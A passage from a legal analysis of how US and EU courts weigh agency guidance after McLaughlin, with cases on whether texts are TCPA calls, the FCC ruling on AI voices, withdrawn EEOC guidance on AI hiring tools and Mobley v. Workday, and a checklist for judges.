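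The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts must interpret the statute themselves and owe the agency's view only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, in which she read the Hobbs Act as barring anyone who had declined to challenge the order in time from disputing it later. Her reading would have kept the FCC's orders stable. But a company that opened after the 60-day window for challenges would have had to follow an order it never had a chance to contest, or ask the FCC to change it.

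### Whether a text message is a telephone call

The TCPA lets people sue if they receive more than one "telephone call" within 12 months in breach of the do-not-call rules. Each violation can cost the sender between $500 and $1,500, so a lawsuit over a large marketing campaign can put millions of dollars at risk. The FCC said in 2003 that another part of the TCPA, on automatic dialing, covered text messages, and for two decades most courts assumed that the do-not-call provision covered them too.

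They may not have examined the question very carefully. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free markets, blames a "precedential cascade" that began with a conclusory FCC order and an offhand assumption by the Supreme Court, after which each court cited the last. The group welcomes the rulings that went the other way, but its account is fair on one important point, since the Supreme Court said in 2021 that it had only assumed that the TCPA covers texts. As with the provisional views on Meta's AI training, a long line of agreement rested on very little independent analysis.

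Agreement broke down on 21 July 2025, 31 days after *McLaughlin*, when trial courts in Illinois and Oregon reached opposite conclusions about text messages, as Troutman Pepper Locke reports. In August a Florida court sided with the company in *Davis v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc*. In the order, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Judge Allen Winsor wrote that no ordinary person would think of a text as a "telephone call". He also noted that the plaintiff had misquoted *McLaughlin* as requiring "appropriate deference" to the FCC. The Supreme Court had written "respect", and Winsor thought a judge could respect an agency's view and still reject it.

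Courts in Texas and Louisiana held early in 2026 that texts are telephone calls, according to JD Supra's *Texts Are Calls Again* and Backman and Taub's *When Is a Text a Call?* (2026). In April a Georgia court held that they aren't. TCPAWorld's *TEXTS NOT CALLS* (2026) notes that the Georgia judge looked for an express delegation of the kind *Loper Bright* allows and found that Congress had never given the FCC power to define "telephone call".

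Two appeals courts have also ruled in 2026, though on different parts of the statute:

- **Ninth Circuit, 13 January.** In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the court held that a text is a "call" under the separate rules on automatic dialing and artificial voices. It relied on the ordinary meaning of "call" and on the intrusion that an incoming text causes. It also quoted one of its own decisions from 2009, when courts still deferred to the FCC.
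- **Seventh Circuit, 14 July.** In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, which began as the Illinois case, the court held that a text is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision. The plaintiffs had received advertisements for home sleep tests, in some cases after replying "STOP".

The Seventh Circuit began with dictionaries from around 1991, which defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance. The first text message was sent in 1992. In nearby parts of the statute, Congress had defined a "telephone solicitation" as a "telephone call or message" but let people sue only over a "telephone call", so the court presumed that a message was something different. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had accepted the FCC's view by leaving the provision alone. The court replied that Congress had added text messages to another part of the law in 2018 and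 could have done the same here.

According to *TEXTS ARE NOT CALLS* (2026), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend companies, the court gave the FCC "appropriate respect". But it found that the FCC's 2024 extension of the do-not-call rules to texts didn't clarify the narrower phrase, because the FCC had issued the extension under a provision about "telephone solicitations".

The Seventh Circuit's comparison of the two phrases is the best argument on either side. The dictionary definitions are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Foley & Lardner, the Seventh Circuit used a definition of "call" that meant to get or try to get into communication by telephone. The Texas judge relied on a 1990 definition that begins with almost the same words and thought it broad enough to include texts.

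*Steidinger* binds trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) warns companies that Indiana and Wisconsin have their own do-not-call laws, which expressly cover texts. Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA* describes a direct conflict between the two appeals courts and predicts that the Supreme Court will eventually resolve it. The conflict is less direct than that, because the Seventh Circuit said that *Howard* concerned a different provision. An appeal in the Eleventh Circuit might also have answered the question, but the parties agreed to drop it in July.

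A company that sends marketing texts nationwide now faces different federal law in different states, and an FCC order can't fix that. But the question of what "telephone call" meant to readers in 1991 was a poor test of the FCC's expertise, because its engineers' extensive knowledge of phone networks doesn't help them answer it any better than a judge could.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) applied the same 1991 law to AI. The TCPA generally requires companies to get a person's consent before calling with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", but doesn't define either term. The FCC concluded that AI-generated voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them". It had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and adopted the ruling 78 days later, shortly after New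 Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to stay home.

Before *McLaughlin*, trial judges in much of the country would have had to accept the FCC's ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial". They can now reject it, but most of them probably won't. The word fits, as Commissioner Geoffrey Starks suggested when he asked what voice cloning is "if not the use of an artificial voice". Machines that read text aloud were on sale well before 1991, so a judge who looks to the word's meaning in that year will find that people already knew of synthetic speech. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit had also described artificial voices as including those that AI originates. In the FCC's consultation, 26 state attorneys general supported the conclusion and nobody opposed it.

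A judge might hesitate more over technology that the FCC didn't discuss in detail. Some call centers use software that changes a live speaker's accent as he talks. A person is speaking, so the FCC's main reason doesn't apply, yet the listener hears sounds that AI has generated. The FCC did say that its ruling covers technologies that "resemble human voices". It also cited an earlier decision refusing to exempt live agents who press buttons to play recorded phrases, but those agents weren't speaking themselves. A court would have to decide about accent software mostly from the statute.

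The Ninth Circuit has already set another limit in *Howard*, a case about a text message with a video attached. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that the plaintiff lost even though the text he received counted as a call. The law regulates how a caller makes or starts a call, and the video would not play until he acted. By that reasoning, a text with an AI-generated voice clip that plays only when somebody taps it would probably fall outside the rule, however the FCC classifies the voice.

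The FCC has a stronger legal position when it grants exemptions, because Congress expressly let it exempt some calls to homes from the consent requirement. If it exempted automated school closure notices with AI voices, a court would ask whether the exemption met the statute's conditions, and couldn't reject it merely because the judge preferred a stricter rule. So a court might defer to the FCC on which calls need consent but give only respectful attention to its view of what "artificial" means.

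Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action, filed in a Texas federal court, that accuses three law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients. The FCC has already answered the main question, so the judge will have little reason to wait for it, but she will have to decide for herself whether its answer is right.

### Guidance that changes or disappears

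An agency can also abandon a reading it adopted carefully. In 2015, the FCC said that people could withdraw their consent to automated calls in any reasonable way. In 2024, it decided that a company must treat a person's objection to one kind of automated call as an objection to all of its automated calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order circulated for the agency's 30 September meeting, would reverse both positions for informational calls. Companies could name a single way to withdraw consent, and a customer who stopped payment reminders could still receive fraud alerts.

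The FCC had good reasons for reconsidering. Banks and consumer groups both told it that customers might miss messages they wanted, and no commenter opposed changing the 2024 rule. Such a reversal deserves more weight than one that merely follows an election. The change is still awkward for companies that built systems around the old rule, even though the FCC had twice postponed the part about objecting to all calls.

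The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on AI lasted less than three years. The commission published a document on hiring software and disability in May 2022 and another in May 2023 on tools that reject some groups more often than others. The second warned employers that they might be responsible for such a tool even if a vendor had designed it. Both documents disappeared from the agency's website in late January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office. Kelley and Malaver-Reyes had complained that the full commission never voted on this guidance. The lack of a vote also made the guidance easier to remove, because the commission had no earlier vote to reverse.

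*Mobley v. Workday* shows what remains when guidance is gone. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, and the company replied that it was only a supplier and that the employers made the decisions. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024.

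On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's main claims against Workday proceed. US discrimination law covers employers' agents, and she reasoned that Workday could be one if employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She rejected his alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't alleged that it found workers for employers. She based both conclusions on the wording of the statutes and on earlier cases.

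The EEOC took down its documents six months later, but Lin's ruling stood and the case continued. If she had held Workday potentially liable because the EEOC said vendors' tools could create liability, the company would have had a strong reason to ask her to reconsider. A judge who uses guidance should therefore identify the part of the statute that supports the same result. If she can't find one, she should probably not rely on the guidance for that point.

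Withdrawn guidance can still be partly right. The 2023 document explained a long-standing rule of thumb for comparing how often different groups pass a test. If 60% of one group and 30% of another pass, the second group's rate is half the first's, and a ratio below four-fifths usually prompts concern. This arithmetic is as useful after the withdrawal as before, and an expert witness can explain it. Under *Skidmore*, the withdrawal counts against the agency's legal conclusions, but less so if the agency gives no reasons for changing its mind.

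Employers that followed the two AI documents took a bigger risk than the court did. Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on a "written interpretation or opinion" of the EEOC, even if the agency later withdraws it. But the agency's regulations limit that defense to a few formal kinds of document, such as signed opinion letters that the commission has approved. Neither AI document qualified, so following them gave an employer some evidence that it had acted sensibly but no immunity.

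### Guidelines under EU law

The EU never had an equivalent of *Chevron*. National courts may depart from guidelines, and the Court of Justice has the last word.

National judges must still consider some guidance that isn't binding. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that the Commission had recommended treating as an occupational disease. The Court of Justice held that the recommendation gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts had to take it into consideration, especially if it helped them interpret binding rules. It is less clear how far this duty extends to guidelines, which aren't formal recommendations under the EU treaty. In practice, courts often give them considerable weight, as the Rome court did with the EDPB's opinion when it annulled OpenAI's fine.

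The Court of Justice can also make guidance outdated before a regulator finishes it. In January 2025, the EDPB published draft guidelines on data in which codes replace people's names. The draft generally treated such data as personal even when held by someone without the key. In September, the Court decided *EDPS v SRB*, in which an EU agency had given the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Court held that coded data isn't personal for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. A national judge who had adopted the draft's approach in the spring might have had to abandon it by the autumn.

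After a ruling like that, the regulator has to change its guidelines, and only the EU's legislators can change the result, within the limits of the treaties. An early mistake by the Court of Justice is therefore at least as hard to correct as one by an American appeals court. But the Commission may submit its views whenever a national court refers a question, so the judges can hear its interpretation even if its guidelines are unfinished. National courts therefore have less reason to wait for the final guidelines before referring a question.

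### A checklist for weighing a document

Jackson's list from 1944 still covers most of what a judge needs to ask. She should add consultation, because it shows whose experience the regulator has heard, and stability, because other people will rely on her ruling for years. The FCC's AI ruling and the EEOC's 2023 document come out very differently:

| Factor | What to ask | FCC on AI voices (2024) | EEOC on hiring tools (2023) |
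|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Who adopted it, and under what power? | The commissioners, in a formal ruling | The agency, without a vote of the full commission |
| Reasoning | Does it get from the words of the statute to the answer? | Yes, though briefly | Partly; it mostly applies an older test to new tools |
| Consultation | Who could comment, and did the regulator answer objections? | The public could comment, and nobody objected | There was no public comment |
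| Consistency | Has the regulator said the same before and since? | It matches a 2020 ruling on recorded phrases | It matched older guidelines, but the agency removed it in 2025 |
| Expertise | Does it rest on facts that the court lacks? | A little; the main question is what a word means | Some, about statistical tests |
| Stability | How easily could the regulator withdraw it? | It would normally need a new order | It disappeared without a vote |

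A judge shouldn't decide how much weight to give guidance by adding up points for factors such as status, consultation, reasoning and expertise. If a document misreads the statute, a court shouldn't follow it, even if it has high official status and followed thorough consultation. A well-reasoned document can persuade a judge even if it is only a draft. Expertise matters only on questions that call for it, so the judge should weigh each part of a document separately.

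The draft guidance in the hiring dispute has little formal authority because it is unfinished. Its proposed test for human review still deserves attention if the regulator explains how the test follows from the statute and answers the main objections. The bias checks require more expertise than the judge has, so she might rely on the regulator's evidence from employers when assessing them, provided that both sides can see it and respond. If the regulator has changed the test since an earlier draft, she should find out whether it had a good reason, such as a study of recruiters, or a poor one, such as a new head of the agency.

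The same questions help if the final guidance appears after her ruling and the chain asks her to change the order about its future hiring. If the regulator only reads "human review" more generously than she did, its disagreement gives her little reason to reopen a question she has already considered. But suppose the regulator tested 2,000 recruiters and found that those who saw a score for ten seconds, next to a short list of the tool's known errors, caught as many mistakes as those who watched the whole recording. She didn't have that evidence when she ruled. If the chain added such a list to its screens, she could allow the ten-second review without deciding that her first ruling was wrong.
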